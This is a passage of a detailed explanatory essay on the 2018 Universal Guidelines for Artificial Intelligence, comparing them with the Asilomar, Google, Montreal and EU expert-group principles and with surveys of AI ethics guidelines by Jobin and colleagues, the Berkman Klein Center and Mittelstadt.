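# The Universal Guidelines for AI among the AI ethics principles of 2017–2019, and the critics of such principles

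## What the Universal Guidelines say and who wrote them

Between 2017 and 2019, companies, governments, professional societies and research institutes published dozens of statements of principle on how to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A reading list in The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), the programme of an event in Brussels, includes the Asilomar AI Principles from the Future of Life Institute, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, a statement on algorithms from the computing society ACM and draft guidelines from Japan. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles in 2019. Nearly all of these texts are soft law, meaning published norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce, so a company that ignores them risks little beyond criticism. A legislature may later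 copy soft law into a statute, or a regulator may use it to interpret an older law.

*Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a civil society coalition called The Public Voice released in Brussels on 23 October, belongs to this wave. It contains twelve rules, most of them a sentence or two long: two rights for individuals, eight sets of obligations for institutions and two prohibitions. The preamble asks governments to adopt all of them in national law and international agreements. An explanatory memorandum from the same month comments on each rule. Under the memorandum, several rules mean less than their wording suggests and at least one means more, so anyone who reads only the rules will misunderstand some of them.

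### The organisations behind the text

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a public interest research centre in Washington, founded in 1994. In 1996 it set up The Public Voice to involve the public in decisions about the future of the internet, mainly by arranging meetings between non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and officials from bodies like the OECD and UNESCO. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute supported the project at first, and EPIC supports it now. Access Now, Privacy International and the Chilean group Derechos Digitales were among the organisers of the Brussels release.

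EPIC was closely involved in writing the Guidelines. Marc Rotenberg, then its president, asked several groups, including EPIC's own advisory board, for input on a one-page document, according to EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines* (2018). Lorraine Kisselburgh, a scholar in residence at EPIC that year, helped develop it. An early version of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 9 October, invites comments, and by 17 October supporters were already collecting signatures. Rotenberg later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which now promotes the Guidelines. In November 2026, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of the next UN Secretary-General matters for AI governance.

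The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the yearly meeting of the officials who enforce privacy law, was a natural place to release a text meant to become law. The Public Voice had held events alongside it before, and in 2009, when the commissioners met in Madrid, the coalition issued the Madrid Privacy Declaration. CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a call for signatures from the council that represents civil society at the OECD, names that declaration as the main reference document for the new text. The theme of the 2018 meeting was also fitting. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, devoted its public session to digital ethics and told delegates in *Choose Humanity* (2018) that they had come to discuss "the human values that underpin privacy and data protection". Digital Watch's *Data protection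 and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI* (2018) reports that authorities from over 15 countries adopted their own declaration on AI during the conference. The programme for The Public Voice's afternoon event lists the heads of the British, Irish, French, Austrian and Argentine authorities as speakers.

### Where the rights and duties come from

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) explains why the guidelines give rights to "individuals" and duties to "institutions". The pairing follows fair information practices, the tradition behind most data protection law. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare wrote the original code in 1973. The first two rules, as given in EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, are that no system of personal records may exist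 in secret and that people must have a way to find out what their records contain and how the holder uses them. The other three, in the paraphrase that Creative Computing (1976) printed, let people stop the reuse of their data for a new purpose without consent, let them correct or contest their records, and require the organisation to keep the data reliable and guard it against misuse.

A right to see a file is of little use if its keeper has no duty to keep it accurate, and a duty of accuracy is hard to enforce if the person who knows the facts can never see it. Gellman (2025), in *FAIR INFORMATION PRACTICES*, notes that these practices underlie many national privacy laws and that international agreement on them has held since the late 1970s. So the Guidelines took a pairing of rights and duties that legislators already knew and applied it to automated decisions.

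Most of the 1973 code is recognisable in the twelve rules, but two parts are missing. The draft of 9 October barred institutions from using data collected for AI beyond its original purpose, but the final version has no such limit. The rules also give people no right to correct or contest the data about them, though the right to a human decision may partly serve the same purpose.

### The two rights

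The right to transparency entitles individuals to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques that produced it. The memorandum puts the main emphasis on adverse decisions, such as a refused loan. It concedes that a person may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but still requires the institution to ensure that an explanation is possible. The right is therefore partly a limit on which systems an institution may use. An institution could use a system whose decisions only a specialist can explain, but not one whose decisions nobody can explain.

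EPIC soon read the same rule more broadly. Three days after the release, it asked the US National Science Foundation to adopt the Guidelines and enforce them across the research the foundation funds. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) go beyond the rule's text by extending transparency to the data and the "human agents" behind a decision, and by calling for institutions to publish the results of their assessments.

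The right to human determination entitles all individuals to a final determination made by a person, with no threshold of importance and no list of exceptions. The memorandum narrows this right in two ways. First, the Guidelines as a whole concern only systems that affect people's rights, so a spam filter is presumably outside them. Second, the drafters accept that a human decision beforehand is sometimes impossible or impractical, as with a self-driving car, which cannot wait for someone to approve its braking. In such cases, the right requires only that a person assess the outcome after the automated system has failed.

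Review after a failure is much more limited than a final decision by a person, and the memorandum does not specify when each applies or who decides that a system has failed. For example, a bank might refuse a woman credit through a system that works as its designers intended. A human decision is practical here, so the rule's plain wording should protect her, but the bank could cite the language about failure and argue that nothing had gone wrong.

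It is also unclear whether a human would decide any better. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who advised EPIC, discussed the draft with its staff. When Rotenberg suggested that the difficulty of defining fairness might be a reason to leave decisions to people, Dwork replied that AI systems do little worse than people. If Dwork is right, the case for human determination has to rest on accountability, meaning that someone must answer for the result. The memorandum defends human determination on that ground and does not claim that people judge more accurately.

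### The eight obligations

The identification obligation requires that the public know which institution is responsible for an AI system. The drafters were concerned that the operator of a system may know a great deal about a person who does not know who the operator is. People who cannot identify the operator have nobody to complain to, which is why the memorandum calls this rule the foundation of accountability.

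The October draft's fairness rule told institutions to ensure that AI systems "do not reflect bias". Dwork objected that an algorithm's fairness is hard to pin down because "there is no source of ground truth". The final rule forbids "unfair bias" and "impermissible discriminatory decisions". Whether or not Dwork prompted the addition of "unfair", it changes the rule considerably. The drafters accept in the memorandum that all automated systems reflect bias, so the original wording would have ruled out every one of them. The rule now depends on what "unfair" and "impermissible" mean, and the drafters admit that there is no simple answer for either. They add only that context matters and that measuring outcomes is not enough. Institutions must also weigh whether a system amplifies existing wrongs. In practice, a court would have to borrow its standard from whatever discrimination law already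 applied.

The assessment and accountability obligation is the rule that the memorandum expands. The rule itself allows an institution to deploy a system only after an "adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks, and makes the institution responsible for the system's decisions. The draft included only the responsibility for decisions. According to the memorandum, a central purpose of the assessment is to determine whether the system should exist at all, and a project that turns out to carry substantial risks, for instance to public safety, should not go ahead. Taken literally, this is very strict, because many useful machines carry substantial risks and the sentence leaves no room to weigh benefits against them. EPIC repeated this position in its comments to the science foundation. It is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same comments, which refer to an acceptable ratio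 of benefit to cost and to risks that an institution has minimised and will manage.

Two of the obligations concern the quality of a system's data and decisions. Institutions must ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid, and must establish where their data came from and whether it is good enough and relevant. The memorandum adds almost nothing about either obligation, but EPIC's comments give examples. A model built on data about young adults in the United States is unlikely to be valid for elderly people in Africa. Amazon's experimental hiring tool learned from the records of past successful employees, who were mostly men, so it picked out the traits of successful male candidates. The final version drops the draft's requirement that decisions be replicable.

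The public safety obligation requires institutions to assess the risks of AI that directs or controls physical devices and to install safety controls. The cybersecurity obligation follows from it, since a hostile outsider can use even a well-designed machine to do harm.

The termination obligation requires an institution to shut down a system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In the draft, the duty arose earlier, if the institution "will lose control". Under the revised wording, by the time the duty arises, the institution may be unable to switch the system off. The memorandum gives no test for when control has been lost. EPIC conceded this in its comments, which called for research on tools to detect the loss. EPIC also extended the rule beyond loss of control to any decision system that an assessment has found unfair, invalid or discriminatory, which would include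 a biased hiring program.

### The two prohibitions

The ban on secret profiling systems repeats the first rule of the 1973 code, with "profiling" in place of "record-keeping". The ban applies to every institution, with no exception for the police or intelligence services, which would be an immediate problem for any government that wanted to write it into law.

The ban on unitary scoring applies only to national governments, which may not keep a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents. The concern in the memorandum is that such a score settles in advance how a person will fare in many unrelated parts of life. The draft had forbidden governments to keep any "score", which would have included a tax office's estimate of who is likely to cheat. Adding "general-purpose" allowed scores for a single task. The wording does not cover city and regional governments or companies, and the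 drafters left companies out on purpose. They saw some risk that unitary scores would emerge in the private sector too, but thought that competition and regulation could conceivably restrain them, while nothing could counterbalance a score assigned by the state. This argument is weaker where a few firms dominate a market, or where a landlord, an insurer and an employer all buy the same score.

### Who signed

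On the day of release, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 NGOs from 30 countries had signed. Two days later EPIC (2018) put the total at over 200 individuals and 50 organisations. Sources disagree about when it reached more than 250 experts and 60 organisations. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives October 2018, but a notice from OSA Archivum, an archive in Budapest, says it took six months of signing, which fits the earlier counts better.

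The signatories include the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and Buttarelli himself. CAIDP's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years* (2023) also lists the security expert Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard. No large AI developer is among the organisations. The totals are best treated as approximate because people signed through an open web form. One "organisation" is a random string of characters from Fiji, and John Podesta, a veteran of Democratic politics in Washington, is listed twice.

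CAIDP reopened the Guidelines for signature in the autumn of 2023 to mark their fifth anniversary. By mid-November a little over a hundred people had signed, more than a dozen of whom listed CAIDP as their affiliation. This second round shows that an organisation still backed the Guidelines, but it is weaker evidence of how far support had spread.

### The claim to be first

EPIC announced the Guidelines as "the first human rights framework for AI", but the dates make this claim hard to sustain. Amnesty International and Access Now had launched the Toronto Declaration five months earlier, on 16 May 2018. Access Now (2018) presented it as a statement on human rights and artificial intelligence, with Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation as its first endorsers. EPIC must have known about the Declaration, since it is in the memorandum's list of references, and Estelle Massé, one of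 Access Now's two contacts for organisations wishing to adopt it, also helped to organise the Brussels event.

The best defence is that the Guidelines have a broader scope than the Toronto Declaration. The Declaration's full title, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, names one right and one family of techniques, while the Guidelines deal with AI in general and cover topics from profiling to physical safety. Even so, the Declaration states that many of its norms apply equally to AI more broadly.

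By another measure, the Toronto Declaration has a stronger claim to the name. It bases its argument on binding international law, cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, separates the obligations of states from the responsibilities of companies, and devotes a section to the victim's right to an effective remedy. The twelve Guidelines cite no treaty and contain no general right to a remedy. Their preamble mentions human rights, but the laws that the memorandum cites for the right to transparency are all data protection and privacy laws.

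The copy of the memorandum on The Public Voice's site omits the Universal Declaration of Human Rights from its references. The omission matters little, because the copy EPIC sent to the science foundation on 26 October 2018 and CAIDP's later copy both include the declaration. EPIC's copy lacks the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which the other two include, so the list was evidently still changing.

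EPIC could fairly have claimed that the text was a data protection framework for AI, general in scope, with human rights as its stated purpose. CAIDP has since used a safer adjective, describing the text as a "widely endorsed" human rights framework in Rotenberg's entry on *Universal Guidelines for AI*, a page of speakers' biographies.

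## How the Universal Guidelines differ from the Asilomar, Montreal, EU and company principles

The Universal Guidelines and the better-known principles of the same years cover many of the same subjects, including fairness, safety and transparency. They differ more in the form of their rules. A right or duty specifies who holds it, who owes it and what counts as a breach. A value names something worth promoting, such as fairness or well-being, but leaves open who must promote it and how much is enough. A pledge is an organisation's promise about its own conduct, so it binds only that organisation, which can withdraw it.

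Suppose an insurer uses an algorithm to set premiums. If customers have a right to know how the algorithm set their premium, a customer who gets no answer can say which insurer failed and what it failed to do. If the rule is only that AI should be transparent, the insurer can reply that it publishes a general description of its methods, and the two sides will argue about whether that is transparent enough. If the insurer has merely pledged to explain its decisions, the customer can complain of a broken promise, but only until the insurer changes its policy.

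The difference is in wording, not legal force. All the texts compared here are soft law, so even the two "rights" in the Guidelines give nobody a claim in court. The wording matters because a legislature can copy a right or duty into a statute fairly directly, but it must decide who owes what to whom before it can make a value enforceable.

The Guidelines do not always meet this standard themselves. The rule on human determination makes clear who holds the right, but not who must provide the human decision. Readers have to infer this from the memorandum, where The Public Voice defines institutions as the entities that develop and deploy AI systems. The fairness obligation names institutions as responsible but does not define what counts as a breach.

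### The four other texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference the institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The institute is a non-profit group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. According to You On AI's *Asilomar AI Principles*, an online guide, each principle needed the agreement of 90 per cent of participants, which probably favoured general wording.

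The 23 Asilomar principles include five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. More than 5,700 people have signed them. Most describe what AI systems should be like and are addressed to no one. The rest are usually addressed to researchers or the teams that build AI. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a state resolution that supports the principles as "guiding values". Such a resolution need not give any resident a legal claim against anyone.

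Google wrote its principles under pressure from its own staff. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Dozens resigned the following month. On 7 June Google published *AI at Google*, which lists seven objectives for its AI and four kinds of application that it "will not pursue". The company called the objectives "concrete standards", but nearly all the commitments begin with "we will", and Google also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. The text is therefore a pledge the company made to itself. Microsoft's principles from the same year list six values for the company's own work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency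 and accountability.

The Université de Montréal began public work on its declaration in November 2017 and presented the result on 4 December 2018, six weeks after the release of the Universal Guidelines. The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles, each with four to ten numbered clauses. The project behind it, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, reports holding some 15 workshops with over 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. A team of mostly Quebec academics then wrote the text. It included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joëlle Pineau, who directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal and taught at McGill University. The Université de Montréal's *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018) also lists eight policy recommendations, including a system for auditing and certifying AI.

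The Montreal Declaration is addressed to politicians and to any person, organisation or company that wants to take part in responsible AI development. It compares its principles to points on a "moral compass" and ranks none above another. It also says that people can interpret them "in legal fashion", and in Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration* one of the participants described them as a basis for new rules and laws. Both the Declaration and the Universal Guidelines therefore aim at legislation, though the Guidelines would take less work to turn into law.

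The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group in June 2018. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group had to produce ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. It published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one of the group's 52 members called the final version "a compromise of which I am not proud", but still the best text on the subject in the world.

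The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and gives developers and deployers seven requirements that a system should meet. These requirements are more specific than most values, but they are still conditions for calling a system trustworthy, and the text does not identify anyone to whom developers owe compliance.

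### Three cases

The table shows what each text offers in three situations: an algorithm refuses someone a loan, a government gives every citizen one general score, and an operator loses control of its system.

| Text | Refused loan | General score for every citizen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Public Voice, Universal Guidelines | "right to know the basis" of the decision; "final determination made by a person" | No national government may keep "a general-purpose score" | "affirmative obligation to terminate the system" |
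| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar AI Principles | No rule on lending; if AI causes harm, it "should be possible to ascertain why" | Use of personal data "must not unreasonably curtail" liberty | "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving systems; no duty to shut down |
| Google, AI Principles | "relevant explanations, and appeal", where appropriate | No technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | "appropriate human direction and control"; no duty to shut down |
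| Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, Montreal Declaration | "justifiable in a language that is understood"; human decision "where time and circumstance permit" | No "oppressive surveillance and evaluation" that imposes a lifestyle | Errors "must imperatively be reported"; no duty to shut down |
| European Commission, the expert group's seven requirements | Explanation "adapted to the stakeholder concerned"; accessible redress | No requirement on scoring | "fall back plan in case something goes wrong"; no duty to shut down |

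The Universal Guidelines and the Montreal Declaration help the refused borrower most, and the Declaration is the more helpful of the two on explanations. It requires any decision that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation to be justified in language that the people affected, or those who use the system, can understand. The justification should also take the form we would expect from a human who made the same decision. The Guidelines do not require an explanation that the borrower can follow. The Declaration also includes a rule that people should know when an AI has made a decision about them.

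The Guidelines' clause on human decisions is stronger on its face than the Montreal Declaration's, because its limits appear only in the memorandum. The Montreal Declaration states its limits in the clause itself, which is more candid but gives a bank that handles thousands of applications a day an obvious argument that time does not permit a human decision on each one.

The Universal Guidelines and the Montreal Declaration differ on who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake. The Guidelines hold an institution responsible for whatever its system decides. The Declaration says that if a system causes harm although it is reliable and was used as intended, it is "not reasonable" to blame the people who developed or used it. If a generally reliable system wrongly refused someone a loan, the borrower could hold the bank responsible under the Guidelines, while under the Declaration there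 might be no one to blame.

The Asilomar principles limit the right to a satisfactory explanation to judicial decisions. Their principle of human control says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A bank that automates its lending has made that choice, so it complies even though the borrower had no say. The EU expert group's requirements include accessible redress, which the Universal Guidelines lack. Google's promise of explanations and appeal applies only to systems that Google designs, not to those a bank builds itself.

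The texts differ more sharply on the general score. Only the Guidelines ban it, and a violation is fairly simple to identify because a national government either keeps a general-purpose score on its residents or does not. The other texts leave the government more room to defend its score. It could tell a critic who relied on the Asilomar principles that the score curtails liberty only reasonably. Against the Montreal Declaration, it could argue that the score measures reliability and imposes no particular lifestyle. The Declaration reaches further, however, because its rule applies to everyone, including the landlords, employers and city governments that the Guidelines leave out. The expert group's full guidelines discuss the scoring of citizens as a serious concern but do not prohibit it outright. Google could at most refuse to supply the technology, and the government could buy it elsewhere.

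In the third case, a hypothetical electricity company's grid software no longer responds to its engineers. Only the Guidelines oblige the company to shut the software down. The Asilomar principles apply at an earlier stage, calling for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The expert group wanted developers to have a fallback plan, and Google promised appropriate human control but did not say what it would do if that control failed.

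The termination obligation is clear, but it may be too simple. It has no exception for cases where stopping a system is more dangerous than letting it run, and shutting down the grid software could black out a city. It also does not require the company to tell anyone, so the public might never learn that the engineers had lost control. The Montreal Declaration would require the company to report the problem to the authorities and the people affected, but not to stop the system. A law that combined the two rules would be better than either.

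The Public Voice claimed in the memorandum that some of the Guidelines' principles were new to "similar policy frameworks", but did not say which. The scoring ban and the termination obligation are the most likely candidates, because neither has a counterpart in the Asilomar or Google principles, the two texts in this comparison that predate the Guidelines.

### Where the other texts are stronger

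The Asilomar principles have much more on long-term risk than the Guidelines. They call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival) in proportion to the expected harm, and they warn against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. They also ask developers to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The Guidelines contain nothing about races between developers, and their assessment obligation applies to one system at a time. The Future of Life Institute also included in the Asilomar principles a right to "access, manage and control" the data one generates, which is close to the rights that the Guidelines leave out.

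The Montreal Declaration is the most ambitious text on well-being and the environment. Its first principle concerns the well-being of "all sentient beings", including animals. Its last covers the energy that data centres use, electronic waste, and damage to biodiversity from the extraction of raw materials. Other clauses cover working conditions along the whole supply chain, techniques that capture people's attention, and monopolies in AI services. Many of these clauses would be hard to apply. For example, AI "must not become a source of ill-being" unless it allows people to reach a greater well-being than they otherwise could, and a company could use that exception to defend almost any product.

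The Universal Guidelines never mention weapons, while several of the other texts address them directly. The Asilomar principles call on countries to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Google ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and the Montreal Declaration states that only humans may decide to kill. The Guidelines' right to human determination would presumably apply to such a decision.

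The High-Level Expert Group gave developers the most practical help by attaching an assessment list to its guidelines. Organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. The final version, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist, followed in July 2020 with a prototype web tool. The Universal Guidelines require an "adequate evaluation" before deployment but provide no questions for it, so an engineering team that wanted to comply would have to write its own. An obvious weakness of the checklist is that developers assess their own work.

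### Are rights too individualistic?

Several of the subjects missing from the Guidelines, such as the environment and competition between developers, involve harm to many people at once. The Public Voice described the protection of the individual as "a fundamental goal" of the Guidelines, and a possible objection to this whole approach is that it may overlook harms that no individual is in a position to complain about.

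Suppose a bank learns from its model that lending in a declining town is unprofitable. It gives every rejected applicant the reasons, and an employee reviews each refusal and confirms it on correct facts. The bank has respected both rights in the Guidelines. Yet shops close for lack of credit, and people who never applied for a loan lose their jobs. Climate change is an even harder case, because nobody can trace an injury to the electricity that one AI system used.

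When CAIDP announced a conference for the Guidelines' fifth anniversary in 2023, it acknowledged part of the problem, writing that "new issues have emerged, such as sustainability and gender equity". But the Montreal Declaration already had a full principle on sustainability in 2018, and the expert group made environmental well-being part of a requirement the following spring. On gender, the Guidelines' fairness obligation already covers a hiring program that rejects women, but not who gets to build such programs. The Montreal Declaration addressed that by calling for inclusive workplaces in AI research and industry. Arik Karim, a youth researcher, wanted addendums to make the Guidelines more inclusive of young people, according to his message of support, which CAIDP published in 2023.

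The objection applies fully only to the two rights. The other ten rules are obligations and prohibitions, which can protect the public at large. A regulator could enforce the public safety obligation before anyone had been hurt. The bank in the example would have to evaluate its model's risks before using it, and a serious evaluation would cover what happens to a town without credit. The Guidelines omit the environment, but they could have included an environmental duty in the same form, such as a requirement that institutions measure and limit the energy their systems use. Basing the Guidelines on rights and duties did not rule this out. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) appeals to human rights and recognises effects on the environment and ecosystems in the same preamble.

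This reply works less well for some of the Montreal values. The Declaration's solidarity principle is that AI must be compatible with maintaining "the bonds of solidarity among people and generations", and a court would probably struggle to tell when a company had breached it. Such goals may have to remain values. Even duties that a legislator could define precisely can be hard to enforce. A borrower who is refused a loan has a strong reason to pursue a claim, but a duty owed to everyone usually needs a public authority to enforce it, and none of the twelve rules creates one.

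## What surveys of AI ethics guidelines found, and whether the agreement means much

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, a review by three researchers at ETH Zurich (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), found 84 documents setting out AI principles. It reported a "global convergence" around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. The review is good evidence that organisations worried about the same subjects, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the same rules.

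### How the review found and coded 84 documents

The researchers did a scoping review, which maps the documents on a subject and what they say without judging their quality. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they searched in stages. Four web pages that collected links gave them 27 documents. They ran six Google searches, for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the first 200 results of each, which added 28. Following references added 17 more, and watching for new releases until 23 April 2019 added the last 12. The Universal Guidelines appeared among the first 30 search results.

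One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into eleven categories. The count for each principle is the number of documents that feature it. In the table, the counts and codes come from Jobin and colleagues, and the last column adds the rules in the Universal Guidelines with the closest wording.

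| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the codes it includes | Closest rules in the Universal Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure | Right to transparency; identification obligation |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, redress | Fairness obligation |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention | Public safety, cybersecurity and termination obligations |
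| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability | Assessment and accountability obligation |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information | Ban on secret profiling |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good | None, though an assessment must cover benefits |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination | Right to human determination, loosely |
| Trust | 28 | trust | None |
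| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy | None |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion | None |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and only the top five appeared in more than half.

Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents diverge in four ways: how they interpret a principle, the reasons they give for it, which subjects and actors they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. The documents differ in all four ways on transparency, the most popular principle. Some call for developers to disclose source code, others for disclosure of a system's limitations or the uses of its data. Some justify transparency as a way to reduce harm, others as a way to help with legal requirements or build trust. Some apply it to automated decisions and others to the way people interact with AI. Data protection authorities and non-profit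 groups mainly propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggest technical solutions.

Responsibility is even vaguer. Few documents define it, and different documents assign it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. The review cites one document, from the software company Sage, for the idea that AI itself should be held accountable in a human-like way.

Some of the proposed measures also conflict. Many documents recommend larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but that is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. The review found no agreement on which principles should take priority or who should enforce them.

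### How far the counts can be trusted

The sample leans heavily towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country issued one on its own. The researchers could include only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and their list includes no document from a Chinese organisation. They acknowledged the language bias and warned that wealthier countries were shaping the debate more than others. Calling the convergence they found "global" therefore overstates it. They also excluded legislation, so the counts cover what organisations recommended or promised, not what the law required.

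The 84 documents also do not represent 84 independent opinions, so some of their agreement is repetition. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, appears three times, with its reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018. The engineers' association IEEE appears twice, with successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft have two documents each. Drafters also read one another's work. The Public Voice, for example, listed the Toronto Declaration among its references.

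At least one count is probably out of date as well, because Jobin and colleagues most likely coded an early draft of the Montreal Declaration. They count six documents for solidarity and cite all six. The Declaration is not among them, although its final text has a whole principle on solidarity. Their review also dates the Declaration to November 2017, when public work on it began, and quotes the phrase "all sentient creatures" from it, where the final version has "all sentient beings".

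### What the review took from the Universal Guidelines

Jobin and colleagues list the Universal Guidelines as reference 40 in their preprint, classify them as the work of a mixed coalition, and record institutions and governments as their audience. They cite the Guidelines at seven points. Two citations concern transparency, where the Guidelines are one of twelve sources on automated decisions and the only source on disclosing who is responsible for an AI system. One concerns unwanted bias. Three concern risk: carrying out audits and assessments, assessing risks, and reducing them. The last is for naming "institutions" as the responsible party, which the computing society ACM had also done.

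The single citation on disclosing responsibility suggests that most other organisations did not ask for an identification obligation. It is one of the plainest rules in the Guidelines and is easy to overlook beside the ban on scoring.

The review's discussion omits much of what makes the Guidelines distinctive. It does not cite them on privacy or on freedom and autonomy, where the ban on secret profiling and the right to human determination seem to belong. It never mentions the ban on unitary scoring or the termination obligation.

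The researchers may still have coded those rules, because their citations are often only examples. The review counts 47 documents under privacy but cites only 31 in its passage on the subject, so the Guidelines could be among the roughly 16 it doesn't mention there. It also omits them from its list of sources on discrimination, although their fairness obligation explicitly covers discriminatory decisions. About two thirds of all the tags concerned something other than ethical principles, such as surveillance, risk or regulation, and the researchers may have filed a ban on scoring or a duty to shut down a system under one of those.

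A more basic problem is that counting by theme, even with perfect coding, treats weak and strong commitments alike. If a company declares that it values privacy and a coalition demands that no institution keep secret profiles, each document adds one to the total for privacy, although the company has committed itself to almost nothing and the coalition wants to outlaw a practice. The categories are also broad. "Justice and fairness" includes both redress and diversity, so a firm that promises to hire a more varied workforce counts the same as a text that gives victims a right to a remedy. Counting by theme therefore misses the Guidelines' main strength, which is the form of their rules.

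The review does record that 24 of the 84 documents address only the issuer's own members, employees or similar insiders, which makes them close to pledges. But its totals for each principle count these documents together with ones that make demands on governments and industry.

Guidelines can therefore share a theme and still agree on very little. The review's passage on transparency cites the Asilomar principles, the EU expert group's guidelines and the Universal Guidelines, although the three differ widely in what they offer a borrower refused a loan by an algorithm.

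### A second survey, with different categories

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They grouped 47 principles under eight themes, which they called a "normative core". Five of the themes correspond roughly to the top five in the Zurich review: transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, accountability, and privacy. The other three are human control of technology, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values.

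Two teams arrived at similar lists, which makes it more credible that the documents they surveyed really share these subjects. But the eleven principles in the Zurich review include no equivalent of human control, the obvious category for both the right to human determination and the termination obligation. How typical the Guidelines look therefore depends partly on which categories the researchers chose.

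The Harvard team also counted how many documents mention human rights, and the result depended on its method. *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (Hilligoss 2019) announced a first version with 32 documents. Just under half of them referred to human rights, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic. In the final version, Fjeld and colleagues put the share at 64 per cent, or 23 of 36. At most 15 documents in the first version can have qualified, so adding four could have raised the count only to 19. The team must have replaced several documents or changed what it counted as a reference.

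Only five of the 36 documents used human rights as their overall framework, which is more informative than a passing mention of human rights, since that is easy to include. The Universal Guidelines would be a borderline case based on their wording, because they aim to protect human rights but cite no treaty.

Some writers think existing human rights law offers a better kind of agreement than any count of principles. Donahoe and Metzger argue that none of the AI initiatives has "anything approaching global buy-in", while the human rights framework already has wide international legitimacy. Their point about legitimacy is fair, but much of the practical difficulty remains. A bank that accepts the right to non-discrimination still has to decide what its lending model may do, and people who accept the same right will disagree about that.

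### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) examines the gap between accepting a principle and knowing what to do. Reviewers had noticed that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The resemblance gave AI ethics some credibility, because the medical principles have influenced doctors and hospitals. Mittelstadt replies that the medical principles had four kinds of support that AI development largely lacks.

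**Common aims.** Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both are supposed to want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells software for criminal sentencing owes its main duties to its shareholders, and the defendant is not its customer.

Medicine has had centuries to develop professional norms for doctors, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. They may also never meet the people their systems harm, or learn of the harm.

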